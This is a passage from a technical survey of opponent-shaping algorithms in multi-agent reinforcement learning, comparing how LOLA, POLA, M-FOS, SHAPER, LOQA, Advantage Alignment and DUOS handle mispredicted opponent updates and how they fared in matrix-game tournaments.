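POLA measures the opponent's predicted update by its effect on behaviour, but like LOLA it assumes a particular kind of update. A real opponent may learn at a different speed, respond later, use another optimiser or learn from noisy samples. Experiments show that a wrong learning rate, a truncated formula and noisy estimates can each ruin the outcome. Calculations show that modern optimisers also cause a problem, but nobody seems to have tested this on LOLA or POLA.

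### The assumed learning rate

In the Ultimatum game, with probabilities as parameters, the LOLA responder's gradient at $p = q = 0.5$ is $1 - 34\eta$. A responder that assumes $\eta = 0.1$ computes a gradient of −2.4 and learns to refuse unfair offers. If the proposer's true rate is 0.01, the correct gradient is +0.66, so the responder should accept more of them. If it instead lowers $q$ from 0.5 to 0.4, then after one proposer step at that rate it earns about 6 cents less than it would have at 0.5.

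The loss is temporary if the proposer keeps learning, because ten of its steps at a learning rate of 0.01 add up to one step at 0.1. The responder roughly breaks even after the third step and earns 26 cents more after the tenth. By contrast, a responder that assumes a rate of 0.01 when the true rate is 0.1 learns to accept unfair offers and never uses its influence.

Hutter varied the assumed learning rate while keeping both agents' true rates at 1. His agents play single games, not repeated ones, but each can simulate how the other will respond to it. A policy consists of four probabilities. One is the probability of simulating the opponent, and the others are the probabilities of cooperating in three cases: when the agent hasn't simulated, when the simulated opponent cooperated, and when the simulated opponent defected. To prevent endless mutual simulation, each agent must act without simulating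 with a probability of at least 0.001. Such a policy can reciprocate as tit-for-tat does, but it responds to the opponent's simulated move instead of the previous one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents made 1,000 updates in each of 100 runs. They defected when the learning rate they assumed for their opponent was far below the true one. Mutual cooperation was almost certain when the assumed rate was about three times the true rate, and it remained the most likely outcome at higher assumed rates. An ordinary iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) gave similar results. Agents that assumed different rates from each other also scored well. Mutual cooperation was worth 30 points, and in pairings of agents with assumed rates of 1, 3, 10 and 30, the average payoff fell below 27 only when both agents assumed a rate of 30.

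The assumed rate mattered far more in Chicken. If both agents swerve, each gets 30, and if they crash, each gets −30. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 40. The table gives agent 1's average payoff in the final game.

| Agent 1 assumes | Agent 2 assumes 1 | Agent 2 assumes 3 | Agent 2 assumes 10 | Agent 2 assumes 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
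| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

An agent that assumes its opponent has a learning rate of 10 or 30 gives way almost completely to one that assumes 1 or 3. Hutter argues that assuming a low rate brings no benefit over naive learning, while assuming a high rate means relying on the opponent to follow its current gradient for longer than it does. Two agents that both assume 3 earn little more than the 20 that naive learners average, so the best rate for competing does little to help them cooperate.

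All these opponents are also LOLA agents, so the experiments combine a wrong assumed rate with a wrong model of the opponent. They still show that the assumed rate alone can determine who wins.

### A response that arrives one update late

LOLA also assumes that the opponent's next step will respond to the agent's new policy, but Letcher and colleagues point out that the response comes one step later. In the 2026 tournament by Lee and colleagues, for example, a naive learner computes its step from the policy the other agent used in the match just played.

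Against a naive learner, the delay costs the responder little. If the proposer learns at the assumed rate of 0.1 and the responder lowers $q$ from 0.5 to 0.4 during the same update, the proposer still moves to $p = 0.6$, so the responder earns \$3.32 instead of \$3.40. At the next update, the proposer responds to the lower $q$ by moving to $p = 0.78$ instead of 0.70, and the responder earns \$4.08 instead of \$3.80.

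The delay matters more if agent 1 changes its policy again before agent 2 responds, because agent 2 is then responding to a policy that agent 1 no longer uses. If the agents took turns to update, agent 1's prediction would have the right timing.

### Extrapolating too far in Chicken

In *COLA*, Chicken was the only game where LOLA's first-order Taylor expansion changed the outcome. At high look-ahead rates, agents using the expansion crashed, while agents using the exact objective swerved.

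The size of the error is easy to calculate. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 go straight. With the payoffs in *COLA*, where a crash costs 100, agent 1's return is

$$V_1 = x - y - 100xy .$$

With both policies written as log-odds, a starting point of $x = y = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, agent 1's initial return is −25. The opponent's gradient is −12.25, so its predicted step takes its log-odds from 0 to −12.25, and it almost certainly swerves. The exact objective then gives agent 1 a return of about 0.5. The Taylor formula multiplies the step by the current slope of agent 1's return, −12.75, and adds the result to −25. This gives an estimated return of 131, although the maximum possible return in the game is 1.

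The error also affects the update, because agent 1's gradient is about 0.25 with the exact objective and 144 with the Taylor formula. Both gradients point towards going straight, since the opponent seems certain to give way. With a step size of 1, the exact gradient raises the probability of going straight to 0.56, which later updates can still correct, while the Taylor gradient raises it to practically 1. If both agents take the Taylor step, they crash, and they keep going straight because the gradient is effectively zero at such extreme log-odds.

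Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) was meant to prevent such arrogance, but its agents crashed too. Hutter found the same failure with his own payoffs and explains why. SOS keeps the shaping term from turning the update against LookAhead, but here the first-order version of LookAhead is also wrong. In the example above it contributes +64 of the total of 144, because it too extrapolates the benefit of the opponent's swerving. The naive gradient does point towards swerving, but SOS doesn't require the update to agree with it. When Hutter used the exact objective, mutual swerving was the most likely outcome for LOLA agents at intermediate rates. In SOS pairs, one agent swerved while the other went straight.

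Truncation can produce the worst outcome for both agents, as two studies with different payoffs and policies found. Using the exact objective avoids this error, but the predicted step still has to be roughly right.

### Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient

LOLA influences the opponent by changing its gradient, on the assumption that a larger gradient produces a proportionally larger step. Most neural networks learn with optimisers that break this link. Adam, the most widely used, keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of its square:

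$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2 .$$

These are its usual settings. Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides them by $1 - 0.9^t$ and $1 - 0.999^t$ at update $t$ to correct for the empty history. It then moves the parameter by $\eta\,\hat m / (\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon)$, where $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are the corrected averages and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. At the first update $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so the step is

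$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon} \approx \pm\,\eta .$$

Adam's first step depends on the sign of the gradient but not its size. In the Ultimatum game, the proposer's gradient is $5 - 8q$. Lowering $q$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises it from 1 to 1.8, but with $\eta = 0.1$ an Adam proposer moves from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.6$ in both cases. The responder loses 8 cents without changing the proposer's step. Near $q = 5/8$, where the gradient changes sign, the responder has much more influence than LOLA predicts. Lowering $q$ from 0.65 to 0.60 changes the proposer's first step from a move to $p = 0.4$ to a move to $p = 0.6$. This earns the responder 70 cents, compared with 10 cents against a plain gradient step.

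Giving LOLA the correct model of this first step would not help. The step is nearly constant on both sides of the sign change, so its derivative and the shaping term are almost zero there. An agent would have to compare policies some distance apart, as POLA's outer loop or a search could do.

Later steps depend on how the gradient compares with its past values. Suppose an Adam proposer's gradient has long been 1 and then rises to 1.8. The naive model predicts that the next step will be 80% longer, but it is only 8% longer. After 20 updates the steps are about 67% longer, and after several thousand they are back to their original length, because $v$, the running average of squared gradients, has risen to match the larger gradient. The naive model is therefore a fair approximation for a while, but wrong before and after.

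Adam may also make an opponent easier to extort. In the simplified IPD from the section on LOLA, agent 2's gradient is $2(p_1 - q_1) - 1$, which is only 0.02 when agent 1's degree of reciprocity is 0.51. At a learning rate of 0.01, a plain gradient learner needs 2,500 updates to go from cooperating half the time to cooperating always. An Adam learner needs 50, the same number it would need against tit-for-tat. A shaper that knew its opponent used Adam could therefore offer a very small incentive and still get cooperation quickly.

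Lee and colleagues had to account for Adam's normalisation in the agent's own updates. In their Coin Game experiments, a learned rule multiplies parts of the agent's gradient by numbers between −1 and 1. Ordinary Adam's normalisation would largely cancel the size of a constant multiplier, so they computed Adam's $v$ from the unmultiplied gradient.

### PPO reuses one batch for many steps

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) differs from a single gradient step in two ways. It collects a batch of play and then takes many gradient steps on it. As Sane and colleagues describe the procedure, the number of steps is the number of passes over the data times the number of smaller batches in each pass. Four passes over a batch in eight parts make 32 steps. PPO also "clips" its objective. For each sampled action it computes the ratio $r$ of the new probability to the old one, and an estimate $A$ of how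 much better the action was than average. It then maximises the average of

$$\min\big( r A,\; \operatorname{clip}(r,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, A \big),$$

where the clip function keeps $r$ between $1-c$ and $1+c$, and $c$ is often 0.2. Once an action with positive $A$ has become 20% more likely, or one with negative $A$ 20% less likely, it no longer contributes to the gradient.

For a proposer at $p = 0.5$, both clipping limits lie at $p = 0.6$, where fair offers are 20% more likely than before and unfair ones 20% less likely. With enough small steps, a PPO proposer ends up near 0.6 whether the responder accepts half of all unfair offers or none, although its initial gradient is five times larger in the second case. Clipping therefore has a similar effect to Adam's normalisation, because agent 1 can change the direction of the update but hardly its length. If the steps are too few or too small to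 reach the limit, the length depends on the gradient again. A large final step can also overshoot, because clipping removes the gradient past the limit but does not stop a step from crossing it.

POLA's proximal update resembles PPO with a KL penalty, but it does not reproduce clipped PPO. With a penalty weight of 1, the proximal update predicts 0.71 if the responder accepts half of all unfair offers and 0.91 if the responder refuses them all, while clipped PPO gives about 0.6 in both cases.

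The failures calculated above remain predictions, because there seems to be no published experiment in which LOLA or POLA trains against an opponent that learns with PPO or Adam. Zhao and colleagues tested POLA's policies only against each other and against a fixed defector. Lu and colleagues used a PPO learner as an opponent in the Coin Game but did not include LOLA-DiCE in the comparison. In the tournament by Lee and colleagues, LOLA and POLA played only the four matrix games, where naive learners take exact gradient steps.

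If the shaping agent itself uses PPO, its designer also has to choose how to spread the shaping gradient over many steps. Sane and colleagues compute this gradient once, before the first step, and add an equal share of it at each step.

### Predictions estimated from samples

When the agents estimate their gradients from play, the predicted step is random. Even if it is right on average, the quantities agent 1 computes from it may be wrong on average. Suppose the opponent's true step would take its log-odds of cooperating to 2, a probability of 0.88, and agent 1's estimate is 0 or 4 with equal chance. The estimated log-odds average 2, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average only 0.74. The slope of the probability, on which the shaping incentive depends, averages 0.134 instead of 0.105. Averaging over many such estimates does not remove these errors, which shrink only if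 each estimate is more precise.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call this compositional bias. They prove that for $K$ predicted steps, each estimated from $N$ episodes, it is at most

$$C\,\frac{(1+\eta L)^K - 1}{L}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimated gradient, $L$ limits how fast the opponent's gradient changes with its own parameters, and $C$ limits how fast agent 1's gradient changes with the opponent's parameters. Using four times as many episodes halves the bound. The bound grows quickly with the number of steps predicted. If $\eta L = 0.1$, the bound for 20 steps is 57 times the bound for one.

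The theory assumes smooth returns and gives only an upper limit, but their experiments with LOLA-DiCE in the IPD agree with it. Learning failed with 128 episodes for the predicted step and succeeded with 1,024. Exact gradients for that step also helped, as did reusing earlier episodes, weighted by how likely the current policies were to produce them. More episodes reduce both random noise and bias, so these results show that the prediction has to be precise, but not whether noise or bias caused the failure. The number of episodes needed also depends on the setup, since the original DiCE experiments had succeeded with batches of 64.

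The Taylor formula multiplies gradients at the current parameters and never evaluates a return at the predicted ones, so its result is unbiased if agent 1 estimates the factors of each product from separate batches. However, the formula can extrapolate too far, whereas evaluating the return at the predicted parameters requires larger batches.

Noise also changes what the opponent really does. If a learner's log-odds of cooperating fluctuate around 2, its average probability of cooperating is below 0.88, by the same arithmetic as above. Russell and colleagues derive this effect for policy-gradient learners with a single probability $x$ of cooperating. Besides the drift from the average gradient, $x$ drifts at a rate of

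$$2x(1-x)(1-2x)\,\Sigma ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the parameter update. This pushes $x$ towards one half from either side. A prediction based on the average gradient omits it. The variance grows with the square of the learning rate, so the omission is minor for slow learners and more serious for fast ones.

### Opponents that adapt without changing their parameters

Weis and colleagues criticise earlier methods for building in assumptions about how an opponent learns. Their sequence models adapt to an opponent within a game without those assumptions. Once such a model's weights are fixed, it does not take the parameter step that LOLA predicts.

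Agent 1 can still influence such an opponent through its ordinary gradient. How the opponent responds to past moves is part of its fixed policy, so $V_1$ already includes the later consequences of agent 1's actions, as it does against tit-for-tat. The games must be long enough for the response to show, and agent 1's model of the opponent must allow for a long memory, because a memory-one model would capture only the average reaction to the last round. How much LOLA's superfluous shaping term would hurt here is an open question.

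### When a wrong prediction still teaches reciprocity

LOLA may not need an accurate prediction to learn reciprocity. In the simplified IPD, suppose agent 2 changes its policy by some amount $h(g)$ that increases with its gradient $g = 2(p_1 - q_1) - 1$. The true shaping term for $p_1$ is then

$$2\,h'(g)\,(2 - p_1 + q_1),$$

and the term for $q_1$ is the same with a minus sign. LOLA replaces $h'(g)$ by $\eta$. This can make the terms too large or too small, but their signs are right for every such learner: reward cooperation and punish defection.

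The size matters only for $p_1$, where the assumed influence must outweigh the immediate loss from cooperating, so overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. Once $p_1 - q_1$ exceeds one half, any learner that reliably moves towards higher returns will eventually cooperate, whether it uses plain gradient steps or Adam.

Several results fit this account. In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated most reliably when they assumed three times their opponent's true learning rate. When he started naive learners close to full reciprocity, their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred updates, while LOLA agents that also mispredicted each other kept cooperating for all 1,000. In the original experiments by Foerster and colleagues, LOLA also coped with estimated gradients and with opponents that did not take the gradient step it assumes. In the 2026 tournament, LOLA came second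 of nine methods in the IPD, although most of its opponents learned in other ways.

The argument holds only if agent 2 keeps learning long enough for agent 1 to regain the return it gives up by rewarding agent 2. With many parameters, even the direction of LOLA's correction can be wrong. Suppose a change in agent 1's policy alters agent 2's updates to two parameters, and these alterations change agent 1's return by +3 and −2 if both parameters learn at the same speed. LOLA assumes equal speeds, so it predicts a gain of 1. If the second parameter learns twice as fast, the true effect is $3 - 4 = -1$. Adam changes relative speeds in this way because it enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients.

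Overestimating one's influence is also safe only when the resulting policy loses little against an opponent that doesn't respond as predicted. In the IPD, a reciprocator loses little against an opponent that never responds, because the reciprocator soon defects too. In Chicken, going straight does push a naive opponent to swerve, as LOLA predicts, but both agents crash if the opponent responds too slowly or expects agent 1 to swerve.

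## Can an agent shape others without predicting their updates?

LOLA and POLA need a formula for the opponent's next update, and the formula can be wrong. An agent can instead learn by trial and error how its behaviour changes an opponent over many episodes. It can also influence the values the opponent assigns to its own actions, or train against opponents so varied that it has to work out how each one responds. These approaches do not need an explicit update model, but each still assumes something about the opponents the agent will meet.

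### M-FOS makes a game out of the opponent's learning

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS; Lu et al., 2022) treats the opponent's learning process as a game, called the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a full episode of the underlying game.

- The state consists of the policies that both agents used in the last episode.
- The action is the policy that agent 1 will use in the next episode.
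- The reward is agent 1's return in that episode.

Between steps, the opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule. In the matrix games this goes on for 100 steps, after which both agents start again from random policies. Agent 1 learns a meta-policy, a network that maps the state to its next policy, and maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} V_1\big(\theta_1^{(t)}, \theta_2^{(t)}\big).$$

As in COALA-PG, the opponent's updates are part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise this sum without differentiating through them. Agent 1 will accept a low return in one episode if the opponent's later behaviour makes up for it.

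The table gives returns per round in the IPD, where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2.

| Opponent | M-FOS | Opponent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. A fixed extortionate policy could not keep the learner below −2 for long, but M-FOS keeps changing its policy. It plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates, then alternates between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The naive learner needs several updates to stop cooperating, and M-FOS profits from the delay. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and plays the best reply to that policy, M-FOS settled on steady extortion and earned −0.71.

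The result against LOLA depends on how M-FOS was optimised. Lu and colleagues tried PPO and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the best of many candidate networks, and reported the better score for each pairing. The genetic algorithm found the policy that exploits LOLA. With PPO, the two agents cooperated, earning −1.03 and −1.02.

Two M-FOS agents can settle on a bad equilibrium of the meta-game, just as naive learners do in the game itself. Lu and colleagues therefore trained agents against only naive learners at first, then gradually replaced these opponents with M-FOS agents. Most of the resulting policies resembled tit-for-tat.

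M-FOS has to play through thousands of complete learning histories, so its designer needs practice opponents that learn roughly as the real ones will. In the matrix games, it also takes the opponent's policy as input. Neural network policies are too large to serve as states and actions, so in the Coin Game one network takes in a batch of recent play and outputs a short vector that a second network uses in choosing moves. Over 16 episodes, M-FOS scored 44.3 against a PPO learner, which scored -24.6. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.6 each, and two PPO learners scored 4.3 each.

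### SHAPER needs only one network

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces M-FOS's two networks with a single recurrent one, called SHAPER. An agent has to remember earlier moves in the current episode to reciprocate, and how the opponent has changed over previous episodes to influence the opponent's learning. SHAPER's memory holds both because it resets only when a new opponent arrives. The network is trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that increase the agent's reward.

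In an IPD with a fixed number of rounds, SHAPER earned −0.1 a round against PPO learners, which earned −2.8. These returns are close to the 0 that a defector earns against an unconditional cooperator and the −3 that the cooperator earns. M-FOS earned −0.6 and its opponents −2.3. Khan and colleagues also tested SHAPER against an opponent that stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER responded by exploiting the frozen policy and earned −0.8, while a version whose memory reset after every episode earned −1.25.

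Shaping had a very different effect in "IPD in the Matrix", a grid game where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and then meet. The coins an agent carries determine how likely it is to cooperate then. Two naive learners each earned 5.6 per episode. When a naive learner played against SHAPER instead, it earned 21.5 and SHAPER earned 22.4. At first, SHAPER picked up nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. That left mostly "cooperate" coins for the naive learner, which earned some reward with them and learned to keep collecting them.

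Khan and colleagues also found weaknesses in the Coin Game. In their version, which always has a coin of each colour on the grid, an agent without memory earned 5.4 per episode against a naive learner, compared with 4.6 for SHAPER. An agent can often tell from the current positions who has just taken which coin, so it can retaliate without memory. A trained agent could also take every coin before an untrained opponent reached it, which prevented the opponent from learning. High scores in this game are therefore not always evidence of shaping.

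### LOQA influences the opponent's values

Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (LOQA), which Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the model of how the opponent learns with a model of how it chooses. Let $Q_2(s,b)$ be the discounted return that agent 2 can expect after taking action $b$ in situation $s$. LOQA assumes that agent 2 prefers actions with higher values:

$$\hat\pi_2(b \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q_2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'} \exp Q_2(s,b')} .$$

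Agent 1 can influence these probabilities because its later reactions help to determine what each action earns agent 2. The update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_{1,t}\Big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t) + \nabla_{\theta_1}\log\hat\pi_2(b_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two agents' actions and $A_{1,t}$ is agent 1's advantage, the amount by which its expected return after these actions exceeds what it could expect before them. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second changes agent 1's later behaviour so that agent 2's action $b_t$ becomes more valuable to agent 2 if it was good for agent 1, and less valuable if it was bad.

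In the simplified IPD from the section on LOLA, where agent 1 cooperates with probability $p_1$ after a cooperation and $q_1$ after a defection, the values of agent 2's two actions differ by

$$Q_2(C) - Q_2(D) = 2(p_1 - q_1) - 1 .$$

This is also the naive gradient that LOLA uses there, adding a multiple of it to the opponent's current policy. LOQA instead uses it as the opponent's log-odds of cooperating, so the assumed opponent cooperates 27% of the time with an agent that never reciprocates and 73% of the time with tit-for-tat. This removes the opponent's parameters, its learning rate and the number of look-ahead steps from the calculation. However, the payoff scale takes over part of their role, so doubling every payoff changes the two percentages to 12% and 88%.

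LOQA agents learned policies close to tit-for-tat in the IPD. In the Coin Game, they earned about 0.3 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators, and lost only 0.05 per step to an agent that always defects. On larger grids, all LOQA runs met the strictest standard for reciprocity up to 6 × 6, and all but one met it at 7 × 7. POLA and M-FOS never met it on these larger grids.

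Once both agents always cooperate, however, they no longer see what follows a defection. Aghajohari and colleagues observed that retaliation in the IPD then weakened. In the Coin Game, the researchers also trained agents against stored earlier versions of themselves, which made the agents harder to exploit.

LOQA still needs the opponent's rewards to estimate $Q_2$. It works only with a limited set of discrete actions, and it cannot shape an opponent whose choices do not follow its action values.

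### Advantage Alignment turns shaping into a modified advantage

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA further. They kept the assumption about how the opponent chooses, but added a number $\beta$ that sets how strongly it favours high-value actions, and ignored the sum in the denominator. The shaping term then contains the gradient of $\beta Q_2$. The standard policy-gradient formula expresses that gradient as a sum over agent 1's later actions, each weighted by agent 2's advantage at that moment. Collecting everything that multiplies a single action of agent 1 gives a modified advantage:

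$$A^*_t = A_{1,t} + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_{1,k}\Big)A_{2,t} .$$

$A_{1,t}$ is agent 1's ordinary advantage, so $\beta = 0$ gives a naive learner. The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done so far compared with what it expected, with recent rounds counting most. $A_{2,t}$ is agent 2's current advantage, which shows whether the present actions are good for agent 2. The product of the bracket and $A_{2,t}$ determines the direction of the shaping effect:

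| Agent 1's past rounds | Current action is good for agent 2 | Current action is bad for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

This is reciprocity written as a learning rule. Suppose that both agents in the simplified IPD cooperate half the time, whatever has happened. If agent 2 cooperated in the last round, agent 1 did better than expected by 1 point on average. Cooperating now costs agent 1 half a point relative to its average and gives agent 2 a full point relative to its own. The modified advantage of cooperating is therefore

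$$-\tfrac12 + \beta\gamma^2 \;\text{ after a cooperation}, \qquad -\tfrac12 - \beta\gamma^2 \;\text{ after a defection.}$$

LOLA's gradients at the same point were $-\tfrac12 + 4\eta$ and $-\tfrac12 - 4\eta$. Both methods reward cooperation if the shaping strength is high enough and punish defection at any strength. More generally, Duque and colleagues prove that if the gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities are orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles to each other), LOLA's shaping term is also a weighted sum of products of the two agents' advantages.

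They also prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, so the method does not push agents away from an equilibrium, whereas LOLA can.

The modified advantage can replace the usual one in PPO, so the method needs no second derivatives and handles continuous actions. Duque and colleagues tested the method in Commons Harvest, where seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of a trained agent played with two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit the others scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63, and the next best method scored 0.94.

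Agent 1 needs agent 2's rewards to compute $A_{2,t}$. Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public in a bargaining game, because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had more information than the PPO agents they compared it with. In that game, PPO agents demanded as much of everything as they could. When trained on the sum of both players' rewards, PPO agents shared well but gave in to greedy opponents. Advantage Alignment agents shared with each other and resisted exploitation.

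### Sequence models can infer how an opponent adapts

In February 2026, Weis and colleagues removed the separate model of the opponent. Their agents learned to cooperate in the IPD by training against both each other and random memory-one policies, without being told which they faced.

The main algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a recurrent network to predict the next action, observation and reward in a game. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the value $\hat Q$ of each action. It then chooses according to

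$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(h,a)\big),$$

where $h$ is the history of the game and $p$ is the network's prediction of its own action. The agents play 20,000 games with this improved policy, retrain the network on all the games so far, and repeat the process 30 times.

Such an agent learns on two timescales. It adapts within a game, which makes it open to extortion, and its weights change over many games, which can teach it to extort others. Early in mixed training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more by its end.

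A standard reinforcement learning method, advantage actor-critic, also reached cooperation in the mixed group but was less stable. When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters produced by this method against each other, the pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some then fell back into mutual defection. The approach also requires choosing training opponents, although it doesn't assume how an opponent learns. The random memory-one policies covered the possible one-round strategies evenly, but a larger game may have no such set.

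### Shaping between language models

Methods that don't model the opponent's updates are natural to try on language models, because differentiating through another model's training would take a great deal of computation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, published in October 2025, adapts the idea behind M-FOS and SHAPER in a method called ShapeLLM. Transformers have no recurrent memory to carry information from one game to the next, so ShapeLLM puts the latest moves and a running count of each outcome in the prompt.

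The shaper and its opponent were both copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Each chose its move by outputting a single token. The opponent trained with PPO after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated after every five games and maximised its total reward across those five. The shaper could therefore learn how its moves affected the opponent's next four versions.

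Two naive language models ended in mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with an average payoff of 1 each. A shaper led its opponent into behaviour that the shaper could exploit, and it did the same in matching pennies and Chicken. In the Stag Hunt and in a version of the prisoner's dilemma modified to favour cooperation, shaping improved the outcome for both players. The main experiments used five random seeds. They show that a language model can influence another's training through its moves alone, but both players were the same small model and neither could reason in text before moving.

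Piche and colleagues had found that naive training makes language models greedy, and in November 2025 they applied Advantage Alignment to such models. They computed advantages by comparing rewards across a group of games, to avoid training a separate network to estimate values. The resulting models earned higher joint payoffs than naively trained ones in the IPD and in games about dividing items, and remained hard for greedy agents to exploit.

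### DUOS learns the update rule itself

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), a method that uses a computer search to find the agent's update rule. DUOS outputs a change to the current policy, as a gradient step does, whereas an M-FOS meta-policy outputs the next policy itself.

After each 20-round match, a recurrent network receives the agent's own payoff table and four statistics for each of the five memory-one states: how often play reached the state, how often the opponent cooperated there, the agent's own probability of cooperating and its average reward. For each state, the network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the agent adds to its log-odds of cooperating. The network's inputs don't include the opponent's policy, parameters, rewards or learning method.

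Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise the agent's average return over a lifetime of 100 matches that starts from a random policy. They added random noise to the rule's outputs and played four lifetimes from each starting point. They then made the noisy outputs more likely if they led to higher returns than in the other three lifetimes. This method avoids differentiating through either agent's learning. At first, 40% of the training weight was on games against copies of the rule, 40% on naive learners and the rest on opponents that nearly always cooperated or defected. Later rounds added opponents trained to exploit the current rule.

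In the IPD, each player scored 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. Over 50 matches with a naive learner, DUOS averaged 3.96 a round and the naive learner 0.90. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%.

To test whether this was shaping, Lee and colleagues used DUOS's final policy, unchanged, from the first match. The naive learner then ended up cooperating in only 14% of rounds. The final policy exploits an opponent that has already learned to cooperate, but it could not have produced that cooperation. DUOS produces it by changing its own policy over time, as M-FOS does.

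When playing copies of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93% of rounds over the lifetime and in nearly all rounds at the end. But training credited each copy in these games with the average of both returns, so DUOS was maximising a joint return, as with the self-play term in Best Response Shaping. This cooperation is therefore not evidence about purely self-interested agents.

### A tournament over five games

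Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in tournaments against up to eight other methods in the IPD, matching pennies, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. Each method's score was its average reward against all the others. In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the IPD.

DUOS came first in the IPD, second in matching pennies, third in Chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth in the Stag Hunt. With scores rescaled so that the worst entrant in each game got 0 and the best got 1, the four methods that played all five games averaged 0.82 (DUOS), 0.71 (SHAPER), 0.61 (M-FOS) and 0.39 (naive learning). DUOS did not shape anyone in the Coin Game. Its rule there could only rescale parts of an ordinary policy gradient, and it learned to leave them almost unchanged.

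The table gives the IPD results. LOLA and POLA both used opponent modelling. M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that sees past moves instead of the opponent's policy, and Reciprocator gives an agent extra reward for reciprocating. The self-play column uses a scale on which the lowest entrant scores 0 and DUOS scores 1.

| Method | Average score | Return against a naive learner | Naive learner's return | Self-play |
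|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 2.90 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| POLA | 1.79 | 3.75 | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.73 | 3.13 | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.93 | 0.62 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | – | – | 0.03 |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 0.09 |

DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings but still had the highest score, because the score counts an agent's own reward, not its lead over its opponent. LOLA came second in a similar way, taking less from the naive learner than most other shapers did but reaching fairly high joint payoffs with the naive learner, Reciprocator and DUOS. All the averages are well below 3, so most pairings were far from full cooperation.

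The methods had unequal information. LOLA and POLA had both payoff tables, M-FOS and the naive learner received the opponent's policy after each match, and Reciprocator could also play 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update.

### Which published results Lee and colleagues could reproduce

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tested their versions of the other methods against comparable published results, where these existed. They fixed nearly all the pass criteria in advance.

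LOLA, POLA and M-FOS passed in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). SHAPER scored 2.97 there, slightly below the required 3.15, and was included with a warning. Reciprocator passed on all eight seeds with its released code but on none with the formula in its paper.

LOQA reproduced its published IPD policy on one of three seeds with the paper's settings and on none of three with the released code's settings. Advantage Alignment failed on all six seeds. Lee and colleagues left both methods out of the tournament.

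These failures concern only the IPD. The case for the two methods is stronger in the Coin Game and Commons Harvest. Advantage Alignment had no released code for the IPD and its paper did not list the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tried two payoff tables. A missing detail could explain the result. Still, the checks suggest that LOQA's success in the simplest test game depends on the seed and settings.

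COALA-PG's last place also needs careful interpretation, because Lee and colleagues trained it only against naive learners. They did not reproduce the mixed-group training that had produced cooperation in the original experiments.

### Why POLA did worse than in 2022

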